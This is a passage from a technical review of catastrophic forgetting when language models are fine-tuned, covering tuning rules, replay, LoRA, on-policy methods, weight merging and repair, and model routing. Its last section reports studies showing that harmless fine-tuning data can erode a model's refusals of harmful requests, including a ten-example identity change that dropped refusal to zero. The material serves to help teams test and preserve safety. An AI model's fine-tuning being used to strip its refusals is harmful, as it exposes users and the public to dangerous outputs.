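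Marek and colleagues put more weight on spare capacity, because they found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. The two explanations are compatible, but capacity cannot fully explain forgetting, since Joshi and colleagues found severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model at high learning rates and almost none at lower ones. An organisation adapting someone else's model controls the learning rate, but not the model's sharpness or spare capacity.

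### Two rules for choosing the settings

Joshi and colleagues propose two ways to choose settings. Let s be a combination of learning rate, batch size and any other settings, G(s) the task gain it produces, and R(s) the retention figure, which is negative for a net loss. The joint-utility rule chooses the settings with the largest sum:

s* = the s that maximises G(s) + R(s)

The budget rule fixes the largest acceptable loss, ε, and then looks for the greatest gain:

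s*(ε) = the s that maximises G(s), subject to −R(s) ≤ ε

Joint utility is convenient for comparing methods but risky for product decisions, because it gives one point on the new task the same weight as one point of average retention, regardless of the product's needs. The budget rule is closer to what a deployment requires. A team with a separate limit for each ability, like the contract-review team, can replace the rule's single condition with one per ability, so that a gain in programming cannot offset a loss in Portuguese.

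Either rule requires retention tests on every trained model, which can take a lot of resources. Joshi and colleagues looked for an easier warning sign in the training run itself, such as the distance the weights had moved or the loss on the new task. None of these measures distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others.

They did find two ways to save work. One is to tune with the three benchmarks named earlier, MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, instead of all nine. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to the same choice of settings on chemistry as the full set, and they picked this set from those 23. The choice among the 23 made little difference. The worst loss of joint utility on tool use and the bar exam was below one point for 20 of them and below 1.4 points for the other three.

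The other saving is a search that tries four settings instead of 21:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If the earlier abilities have fallen by more than two points on average, try a lower rate. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time until no rates are left.
3. Take the run with the highest joint utility and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If that improves the result, repeat the search at the new size. If not, stop.

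With seven learning rates, the halving search takes three runs, and checking a larger batch takes one more. When Joshi and colleagues applied the procedure to their completed runs, it found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the setting it found was 2.72 points below the best in joint utility. The best bar exam run lost 9.9 points of earlier ability, and a search that turns back after a two-point loss is unlikely to reach it. Missing that run matters little to a team that strictly limits how much earlier ability the model can lose.

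### Changing the learning rate or the loss as training proceeds

A single learning rate has to serve both the start of training, when the material is unfamiliar, and the end, when the model has learned most of it. Prashant and colleagues' method, FINCH, adjusts the rate to the current loss L:

η = κ / √L

Here κ is a constant that scales the learning rate. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The formula follows from the paper's upper bound on forgetting, which grows with η√L, so this choice keeps the bound constant during training. In practice, the method smooths the loss over recent batches and caps the learning rate.

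The researchers tested FINCH on the fictional authors, chemistry and the Galician language, with two models of four and eight billion parameters. For each of the six combinations, they averaged the changes in score on four general benchmarks. These averages added up to −61.9 points for ordinary SFT and −3.9 for FINCH, a 93% smaller loss. But they had tuned ordinary SFT for the new task alone, and the low-rate version of SFT lost only 4.9 points in total. FINCH's main advantage over low-rate SFT was in learning the new tasks, where it scored 83.3% against 65.8% on the fictional authors with the smaller model, and 65.0% against 56.7% on chemistry. FINCH adds almost no computation. The proof assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in the experiments, and the researchers did not test models above eight billion parameters.

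Loss reweighting leaves the learning rate unchanged and adjusts how much each token or example counts toward the loss. TALR, from Lin and colleagues, multiplies a token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model already gives that token and τ is a constant. This reduces the influence of unlikely tokens, which tend to cause the largest changes to the model's weights. STM ignores tokens above a loss threshold, and FLOW gives more weight to whole examples on which the model already has a low loss.

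Lin and colleagues found that TALR balanced domain gains and general ability better than L2 regularisation (a penalty on moving the weights), LoRA, model averaging and FLOW. However, Prashant and colleagues found that TALR reached only 62.5% on the fictional authors, and that STM reached 53.8%, barely above the untrained model's 53.5%. The model assigns low probability to tokens such as an invented author's birthplace, so these methods suppress what the training is meant to teach. They did better where the new material was less strange. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on chemistry with STM scored 55.0%, close to the 55.8% of ordinary SFT, and its average score on the general benchmarks fell by 0.8 points, compared with 9.6 for ordinary SFT.

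### General data and replay

Mixing general examples into the training data is the most familiar remedy. If the mixture exercises an old ability, the training has a reason to preserve it. *Replay* is the stricter form, in which the old material comes from the model's earlier training or imitates it. The trainer minimises

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

where λ sets how strongly the replay term counts.

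Many organisations cannot obtain the base model's original training data, but Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. They prompted a one-billion-parameter Llama model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pre-training data, such as the start of a medical paper, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

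They compared two forms of the replay term. One trains the model to predict the next token of the replay text, as in ordinary SFT. The other penalises the KL divergence between the base and adapted models, a measure of how far apart their probabilities for the next token are:

KL(base ‖ adapted) = Σᵥ p_base(v) log( p_base(v) / p_adapted(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, both on text from the model itself and on public data from another model's pre-training. Next-token training on that public data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn a second new body of text, while the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions.

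In Marek and colleagues' smaller experiments, replay also let them use a high learning rate without the usual damage, so the model reached its target sooner. The KL version needs the base model's probabilities for every replay token, which usually means running a frozen copy alongside. Marek and colleagues tested the Llama model with multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and general knowledge, and such tests often miss damage to written answers.

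Replaying text that resembles web pages and code is unlikely to preserve the model's ability to call tools or hold a conversation. The contract-review team would do better to give the base model Portuguese contracts, tool-use sessions and follow-up questions, check its replies, and use the good ones as replay data. The team should keep these prompts separate from the ones in its release tests.

Thede and colleagues' results suggest that adding general data does not reliably prevent forgetting. They compared training on legal data with training on an equally large sample of Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. Neither caused consistently less forgetting. Training on Tulu 3 better preserved output formats and robustness to rewording, but it preserved mathematics and refusal of unsafe requests less well. In another experiment, they removed the general examples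 from their legal mixture, and again some abilities improved and others declined. Marek and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because general examples written by someone else are also new material for the model, with their own length and style.

*Finetune Once* (2025) describes data mixing as the best of the usual options for balancing general and domain performance, but the right ratio varies by domain. Trying all five whole-number ratios of general to domain data from 1:1 to 5:1 means processing 20 times as much data as the domain set contains.

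A developer that trains its own model from the start can include domain data in pre-training. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pre-trained with a small share of domain data needed less adjustment in fine-tuning, learned more and forgot less. Few organisations that adapt an existing model have this option.

### LoRA

LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning, and teams often choose it for that reason alone. Its rank limits the changes it can make to the model's weights. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *PEFT-Arena* that evaluations of LoRA and similar methods have mostly measured performance on the new task and overlooked how well the model keeps its earlier capabilities.

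Thede and colleagues measured both and found that raising the rank improved the model's performance on legal tasks but made it forget more. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ had the same effect at ranks 8, 16 and 32. Merging the adapted weights with the base model's produced a similar trade-off. LoRA gives a team another way to control how much the model changes, but in these experiments it did not separate the wanted changes from the rest.

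Other results are less favourable to LoRA. When Prashant and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the fictional authors, it lost an average of 7.4 points on the general benchmarks with LoRA and 9.6 with full SFT, but on TruthfulQA it lost more with LoRA, 16.4 points against 13.9. After Galician training, its score for following instructions fell by 45.6 points with LoRA and 25.1 with full SFT. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. A team that uses LoRA to save memory should therefore tune and test it as carefully as any other method.

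### The dispute over on-policy training

SFT is called off-policy training because the model learns from answers it did not generate. In on-policy training, the model generates an answer and the trainer scores or corrects it. Suppose a model solves a chemistry problem correctly in one of five attempts. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answer more likely, while SFT teaches it another author's solution, including the vocabulary, length and layout.

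The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in terms of the direction of KL divergence. SFT corresponds to forward KL, which averages over samples from the target answers, so the model has to make every example answer likely, however unlikely it was before training. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, which averages over samples from the model, so training can concentrate probability on good answers that the model was already likely to produce.

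In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when both performed similarly on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task. Many different models can solve that task, and reinforcement learning tended to find one close to the base model, whereas SFT could end up arbitrarily far from it.

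Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to its on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model as it trains. A simple reinforcement method resisted forgetting as well as GRPO, a more elaborate one that scores several attempts at the same prompt against each other. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the original model had generated all the answers before training. Generating new answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting and took less compute than generating them at every step.

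Joshi and colleagues reply that much of the gap comes from badly chosen SFT settings. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with Llama models, first at the high learning rates in the released training script and then at lower rates with smaller batches. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other abilities, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, high rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
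|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Lower rates removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. GRPO still had an advantage on the one-billion-parameter model, where it kept almost everything and SFT lost three or four points. The reruns also did not include Chen and colleagues' experiment with self-generated answers, so they do not explain its result.

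Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many projects have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for such projects. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer to the prompt. A second copy, the teacher, has the example answer in its input and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. SDFT depends on the model's ability to use an example in its prompt, so a team considering it should first check whether prompting alone is enough.

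Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report higher accuracy on new tasks and far less forgetting than with SFT. Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with both methods tuned under the same rules. The second and third columns give the results with the highest joint utility, and the last two give the greatest gain within a budget of two or three points. All figures are percentage points.

| Task and method | Gained | Lost | Gain, budget of 2 | Gain, budget of 3 |
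|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

SDFT and SFT are close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. Much of that difference is in mathematics, where the score fell by about 19 points after bar exam training with SFT and two with SDFT. Instruction-following scores fell by about 23 points with both methods, so on-policy training did not preserve every capability. SDFT was better on the bar exam again with a 14-billion-parameter model. It gained 24.6 points on the exam and lost 3.0 on earlier capabilities, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3.

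SDFT also needs tuning. When Joshi and colleagues chose its bar-exam settings by new-task score alone, the model gained 0.1 points on the new task but lost 3.1 more points on earlier capabilities. SDFT tolerates a wider range of learning rates than SFT, which helps a team that can run only a few trials. However, it has one more setting to tune, and Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes 1.9 times as much computation as SFT for training and 1.3 times as much for training and evaluation together.

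The evidence suggests that SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting, even though it is off-policy. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the run in which tool-use training had erased most of the model's chemistry ability. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches in the tool-use stage, SFT preserved that ability. But on-policy training still helps when a task requires a large change, as the bar exam apparently did. *RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on distance from the base model. That would explain both results, because small SFT steps and on-policy updates both keep the model close to the base.

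A team can also make its examples more like the model's own writing. In *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the base model first rewrites each example answer in its own style, and a filter rejects rewrites whose meaning has drifted. Another model combines the rewrite with the original, and training on the result includes a form of on-policy distillation. On three models of three to four billion parameters, domain accuracy was 23.2% higher in relative terms than with ordinary SFT, and instruction following was 10.2% higher, which recovered only part of what SFT had lost.

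### Preference optimisation compared with SFT

DPO is also hard to reconcile with the on-policy explanation, because it usually trains on a fixed set of answers yet causes little forgetting. Thede and colleagues measured an average relative change in earlier capabilities of −12.66% after SFT and −2.43% after DPO. Because the SFT and DPO runs used different data, they repeated DPO with the number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size matched to SFT, and the change was −2.71%. They also tried GRPO on three models. The average change was about −4%, with larger losses in instruction following and output format for Llama.

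DPO caused less forgetting than SFT even though it improved legal performance more. Its average relative gain on LegalBench over the seven models works out at 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for SFT. But on a medical test, classifying the relationships described in biomedical papers, SFT improved all seven models, while DPO made two worse and left one unchanged. Preference pairs teach a model which of two answers is better, and this may be a poor way to teach it a classification it does not know. An organisation that has only a file of past work may also have to create the rejected answers that DPO needs.

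### Why the studies disagree

Thede and colleagues found heavy forgetting with SFT, while Joshi and colleagues found little on two of their three tasks. Tuning is one reason for the difference. Thede and colleagues used a standard recipe for all their models, with learning rates chosen so that SFT and DPO would perform similarly in the domain. Joshi and colleagues searched 21 settings with retention in mind, so their results show what careful tuning can achieve. *RAFT* also used a fixed learning rate, and it ran the competing methods with their recommended settings, so some of its lead might disappear with tuning.

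The learning rate alone cannot explain the difference. Thede and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for SFT, a tenth of the low rate in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use comparison. But they trained on 60,000 examples, while Joshi and colleagues used about 3,000 to 8,100, counting both passes over the data. More examples mean more updates, which give the model more chances to drift. A learning rate that was safe in a published study may not be safe with another model or a larger data set.

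The tests differ too. CapTrack counts changes in response length, formatting and willingness to answer an incomplete request, and some of these measures fell by more than a third after SFT. Joshi and colleagues' nine tests don't measure these directly. CapTrack also reports relative changes, which look larger than the percentage-point changes that Joshi and colleagues report.

Finally, the models learned different amounts and different kinds of material. A method can look safe because it taught the model almost nothing, as STM did with the fictional authors. Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam test contains many reworded training questions, so a good score reflects memory as well as legal reasoning. It was also the task on which forgetting was hardest to avoid with SFT. A fair comparison holds the task gain roughly equal and then compares what the models lost under each method. A team choosing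 between SFT, replay and SDFT would therefore tune each method on the team's own data, discard the runs that miss the required gain, and compare the rest against the limits in its retention list.

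## Restoring lost capabilities or keeping the base model available

A carefully trained model can learn its task but still miss one of the limits on the retention list. The team can then train again with other settings, repair the adapted model, or keep using the base model for the work that the adapted model now does badly. Before choosing a repair, it helps to know whether the ability is gone or only harder to elicit, because a better prompt or brief retraining can do little once the knowledge has been erased.

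### Whether the ability is really gone

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that many sudden drops in performance leave the underlying knowledge intact. They call this spurious forgetting. They trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 other people, accuracy on the first questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

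Next they took copies of the model saved at different stages, trained each copy for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the extra training could not have supplied the answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in the copy from the end of training, so the model had retained most of the facts.

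They report a similar recovery for refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity cut its score on a test of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would score as well as one that refused only harmful requests.

Hidden and erased knowledge can also occur in the same training run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a small model first learned two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained on new biographies that overlapped only with set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly returned even though the model never saw set A again, and then slowly and permanently declined.

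The paper traces the collapse to the model's internal representations of the old facts all shifting in the same direction early in training on the new facts. This shift favours the new answers and hides those of set A, but it shrinks once the model has learned the new facts, and the old answers reappear. The representation of each old fact also drifts slightly, and this drift builds up into lasting loss. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, there was no collapse, only a slow decline in both. A single low score during training therefore can't distinguish a temporary collapse from lasting loss.

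Researchers disagree about where spurious forgetting happens. Zheng and colleagues trace it mainly to the model's bottom layers, which process the input first. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes it to disruption in the first few tokens of the answer, and argues that retraining only the output layers can undo it. Both papers favour freezing the bottom layers during training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy on the earlier task from 11% to 44%, while none of the other methods they tried that don't store old data exceeded 22%. Even 44% is far below the accuracy that brief retraining recovered.

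A team can run a small version of the same check by first giving the adapted model a clear instruction and a few worked examples. If that restores the ability, changing the product's prompt may be enough. Otherwise, the team trains a copy of the model on a few dozen examples of the lost ability and tests it on different items. A quick recovery suggests a short repair stage will work. If the score stays low, the team probably needs the base model's weights, or the base model itself.

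### Merging the adapted and base weights

Weight merging combines the adapted model with the model it came from. The simplest version, linear interpolation, computes every weight as

W_merged = (1 − α) W_base + α W_adapted

where α, the merging coefficient, usually lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the adapted model. With α = 0.3, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.53. This is the same as keeping the base weights and adding a fraction α of each change, so with LoRA the team only has to scale the trained addition by α.

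Merging needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than the adapted one. Merging partly restores the old weights, so it can recover knowledge that training erased, but it also undoes the useful changes by the same proportion. Abilities do not change in proportion to the mixing weight α, so a team has to build several merged models and test each one.

Thede and colleagues merged legal models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, made by supervised fine-tuning, with their base models. They used TIES, which discards the smallest parameter changes before merging, and kept only the largest 10%. Giving the adapted model more weight improved results on legal tasks but increased forgetting. They then compared six merging setups, including plain interpolation and methods that drop changes at random, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All six had this trade-off, though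 it was steeper in some than in others.

*Thomson* got a better result with continual pre-training. Its experiments used learning rates from 2×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁵ and budgets from 20 to 200 billion tokens. Training strength, measured as the product of the two, varied by a factor of 100. Each trained model was merged with its predecessor at ratios from 1:9 (α = 0.1) to 10:0 (no merging). Every model then received the same amount of post-training.

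Strong training followed by a conservative merge, which keeps only a small share of the new weights, beat gentler training on both domain performance and general capability. The gentler methods (LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs) protected general abilities but weakened domain learning by about as much. After post-training, none of them beat a baseline that had skipped continual pre-training. The merged model beat that baseline on both measures.

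The two studies share authors and both measure retention with CapTrack, so the choice of tests probably explains little of the difference. But the training was very different. Thede and colleagues merged after SFT on 60,000 examples, while the Thomson team merged after training on billions of tokens, about a third of them general data meant to preserve old abilities. The baselines also differed. Thede and colleagues measured legal performance against the same model before merging, which is a hard baseline for a merged model to beat. The Thomson team compared merged models with models that were trained more gently and with models that had no continual pre-training.

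The most important difference may be what happened after the merge. In the main CapTrack experiment, the merged model was the final model, so no later training could restore the legal skill lost in the merge. In the Thomson sweep, post-training could turn the remaining domain knowledge into better answers. Thede and colleagues' test of DPO on a merged SFT model supports this explanation, since the model regained some legal performance and kept part of the improvement in retention, though the trade-off remained. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

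A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand examples and plans no training after the merge is closer to the CapTrack setting, and should expect to lose some of the gain from fine-tuning. If it can train further, it could run DPO after merging. DPO also recovered some losses without merging. The company could also train further on general data, but the Thomson team warns that the cost of this rises with the amount of forgetting.

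### Removing the weaker changes

Plain interpolation shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same factor. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, try to separate them, using only the base and adapted weights. For each weight matrix, their method, DG-Hard, works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the adapted weights to get the change, Δ.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write Δ as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value.
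3. Delete every pattern whose strength is below a threshold. For a square matrix, this is about 2.86 times the median strength.
4. Add the remaining patterns to the base weights.

The method assumes that learning the task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between training batches produces many weak ones. The threshold comes from random matrix theory, so there is no coefficient to tune. The repair takes minutes on a single GPU for models of this size.

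Abro and Tahir fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and a three-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of seven tasks, then ran nine other benchmarks on each of the 14 resulting models. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than three. This table compares DG-Hard with linear interpolation.

| Measure | DG-Hard | Interpolation |
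|---|---|---|
| Share of each loss recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Share of gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| New-task accuracy kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Little-changed scores kept within three points of the base model | 85.4% | 90.2% |

DG-Hard's clearest advantage is that it keeps the gains on other benchmarks. Interpolation is about as good at undoing damage, and it was better on the most severe losses. After training on medical questions, the Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The reported recovery rates imply that DG-Hard brought it back to about 82% and interpolation to about 86%. On the overall balance of old and new abilities, DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen comparisons and tied one, while interpolation won four of the seven on Llama and tied two.

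The method can delete useful knowledge if training spread it thinly over many weak patterns. It also suits full fine-tuning better than LoRA. A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 patterns with nonzero strength, so in a large matrix the median strength is zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the method removes nothing.

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, suggest a cruder rollback that takes two related models and copies selected layers from the one that does better on a task into the other. They choose the layers whose activity differs most between the models. The evidence is thin because they tested small models on 50 mathematics questions, and the best results come from trying five different numbers of layers. In one case the score rose from 36% to 40%, a difference of two questions.

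### Adding a repair beside the adapted model

A team can leave the adapted weights unchanged and add a separate correction that switches on only when needed. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network that takes the model's internal states as input and adjusts the last one before the model chooses a token. A gate sets the strength of the correction between 0 and 1 based on the prompt. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the new domain. At 0, the model behaves exactly as it did before the repair.

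Tang and colleagues also avoid training a new repair for every model. They first train repair networks for several models adapted from the same base. They then train a hypernetwork to produce such repairs from a summary of how each model's internal states differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts. The hypernetwork can produce a repair for another adapted model in one step, without data from that model's domain.

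They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 12 LoRA adaptation tasks and 15 general benchmarks. In the main comparison, they trained the hypernetwork on nine tasks and tested it on the other three. Averaged over those three, Qwen's general score rose from about 54 before repair to 61 after, compared with 63 for the base model. Llama's rose from about 45 to 51, compared with 57 for the base model. Overall, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the adapted models' score on the new tasks.

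Recovery varied across the tests behind these averages. Training the Qwen model to classify contract clauses lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 56.1% to 22.0%, and the repair raised it only to 34.8%. On one fixed-option test, however, the repaired model scored 65.4%, compared with the base model's 51.4%. The repair networks had learned from labelled general examples how to answer better, so the averages include new gains that offset unrecovered losses.

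The gate matters because leaving the correction on all the time raised general scores but lowered scores on the new task. A single repair shared by all the Qwen models scored only 2.24 points lower on the general tests than repairs fitted to each model. An organisation with just one adapted model could train its repair network directly, which needs labelled general examples and unlabelled prompts from the domain.

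### Keeping the base model in use

If a single set of weights can't meet all the limits, the product can use both the base model and the adapted one. The simplest way is to send each request to one of them under a fixed rule, for example by language. With LoRA, this takes little extra memory, because the system can run the base model by leaving out the weights that LoRA added.

Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, switch between the models within an answer. Their method, Critical-Point Routing, trains a small router on cases where the base model would choose the wrong next token and the adapted model would choose the right one. In use, the base model runs at every step, and the router reads its internal state to estimate the chance p that the adapted model is needed. To prevent rapid switching, the system averages this estimate with its previous running average m:

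m_new = 0.5 m_old + 0.5 p

It uses the base model below 0.35 and the adapted model above 0.65. In between, it mixes their probabilities, giving the adapted model a weight of m.

Ki and colleagues tested the method on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each adapted to mathematics and to medicine. On Llama, SFT raised average mathematics accuracy from 38.3% to 54.9% but lowered the average on three general question sets from 63.4% to 48.9%. With routing, the system scored 60.4% on mathematics and 62.8% on the general sets. It used the adapted model for about a third of the tokens, which were mostly numbers and arithmetic symbols in the mathematics examples.

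The paper's results are less clear-cut than its conclusion that keeping two models avoids a trade-off that a single model cannot. A single Llama model trained with LfU, a method that limits changes to the model's internal representations, scored 59.0% on mathematics and 63.1% on the general questions, almost the same as the routed system. On Gemma, though, LfU did much worse than routing.

Routing can also lower a strong specialist's accuracy in its own domain. In a test by Ki and colleagues, OpenMath2, a public mathematics model built on Llama, scored 85.4% on mathematics by itself but 73.0% with routing. General accuracy rose from 45.2% to 64.1%, so the tradeoff might suit a general assistant but not a mathematics service. A router that picked one model for each whole request also did poorly in their main tests. But they used a released router without training it for these domains, so the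 result is weak evidence of how a routing rule designed for a particular product would perform.

Each repair has its own running costs and adds ways for the system to fail.

| Method | What the team needs | Extra cost in service | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Both sets of weights, and tests at several values of α | None | It removes part of the new skill |
| DG-Hard | Both sets of weights, and a decomposition of each changed matrix | None | It deletes useful but weak changes |
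| HyperRepair | A hypernetwork trained for the same base model, and 150 general prompts | A small network runs for every token, adding about 0.13% to the parameters | The gate misreads a prompt, especially one that mixes domain and general work |
| Critical-Point Routing | A trained router and both models in memory | Answers take 1.40 to 1.44 times as long as with the adapted model alone | The router picks the wrong model partway through an answer |

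With either of the last two methods, replacing the base or adapted model could also make the gate or router unreliable, because each depends on the internal states of the models it was built for.

### Testing the repaired model as a new model

A repaired model can have faults that neither the base model nor the fine-tuned model had. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, the base Qwen model refused 95.0% of harmful prompts on one safety test, and the version trained on medical questions refused 99.5%. After being repaired with DG-Hard, the model refused 91.5%. It also did slightly worse than both earlier versions on a separate measure of how harmful its answers were. DG-Hard had improved safety scores for several other models, so a team could easily have assumed that it would help here too.

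Repairs also lowered some scores that fine-tuning had barely changed. Of these 41 scores, six were at least three points below the base model's after DG-Hard, and four were after interpolation. Re-running only the tests that the adapted model had failed would have missed these losses.

The team therefore has to rerun every test on the retention list, along with the tests of the new task. It can use its development tests to choose α or a router threshold, but it should keep the release test for the version it selects. With a gate or router, it should test the complete system, including prompts that mix both kinds of work. For the contract-review assistant, it could test a Portuguese contract with a question in English and a request for JSON output. Either model might handle each part well on its own, but switching between them partway through could still produce an invalid file.

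## Checking safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning

The contract-review team put refusing harmful requests on its retention list, although its training data are old contract reviews with nothing dangerous in them. Almost any retention list needs this item, because a base model learned to refuse and to answer honestly during post-training, and further training can weaken these behaviours just as it can weaken mathematics or Portuguese. For example, Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam training made a model worse at both refusing harmful requests and avoiding common misconceptions. The base model's published safety results were measured on different weights, so they can't be used to show that the adapted model is safe.

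### How much safety ordinary data can cost

This finding comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained two models for one pass on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score.

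| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety degraded consistently more in some categories of harm, including malware and fraud, than in others, so a test set that covers only a few categories can miss the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, so a team that chooses small batches to preserve general abilities should still check refusals separately.

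The broadest evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 adapted versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with LoRA on 1,600 examples. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

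The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. In the LoRA runs on seven of the models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and coding instructions in 15 of 21. GSM8K and medical exam questions (MedQA) mostly changed refusal by a few percentage points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which answered 23 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests after training on GSM8K.

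In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found more damage to safety from tasks of this kind than Cao and colleagues did. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on each of seven tasks, including GSM8K and MedQA. After GSM8K, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 31% of harmful requests. These runs used four to six times as many examples as Cao and colleagues used and adapted more parts of each model, which may explain the difference. Raising the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁴ made the loss of safety much larger on most tasks. It also raised accuracy on most of them, so a team that chooses the learning rate only by accuracy on the new task will tend to pick the less safe one.

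The random seed also affects how safely a fine-tuned model behaves. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three seeds, and the share of harmful requests answered differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A team that retrains a model therefore needs to test it again, even if the recipe is the same.

### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes without testing either. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its caution.

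Cao and colleagues tested one version of the forgetting explanation, that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, on each base model and then applied it unchanged to the adapted versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, even in one that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. But just before the answer began, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the base model's separation, compared with 87% for the others.

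So the adapted models still encoded the harm, but the signal had faded by the point where a refusal would start. This fits how quickly refusals recovered in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. However, a probe does not show whether the model uses the information it detects, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the fading causes the lost refusals.

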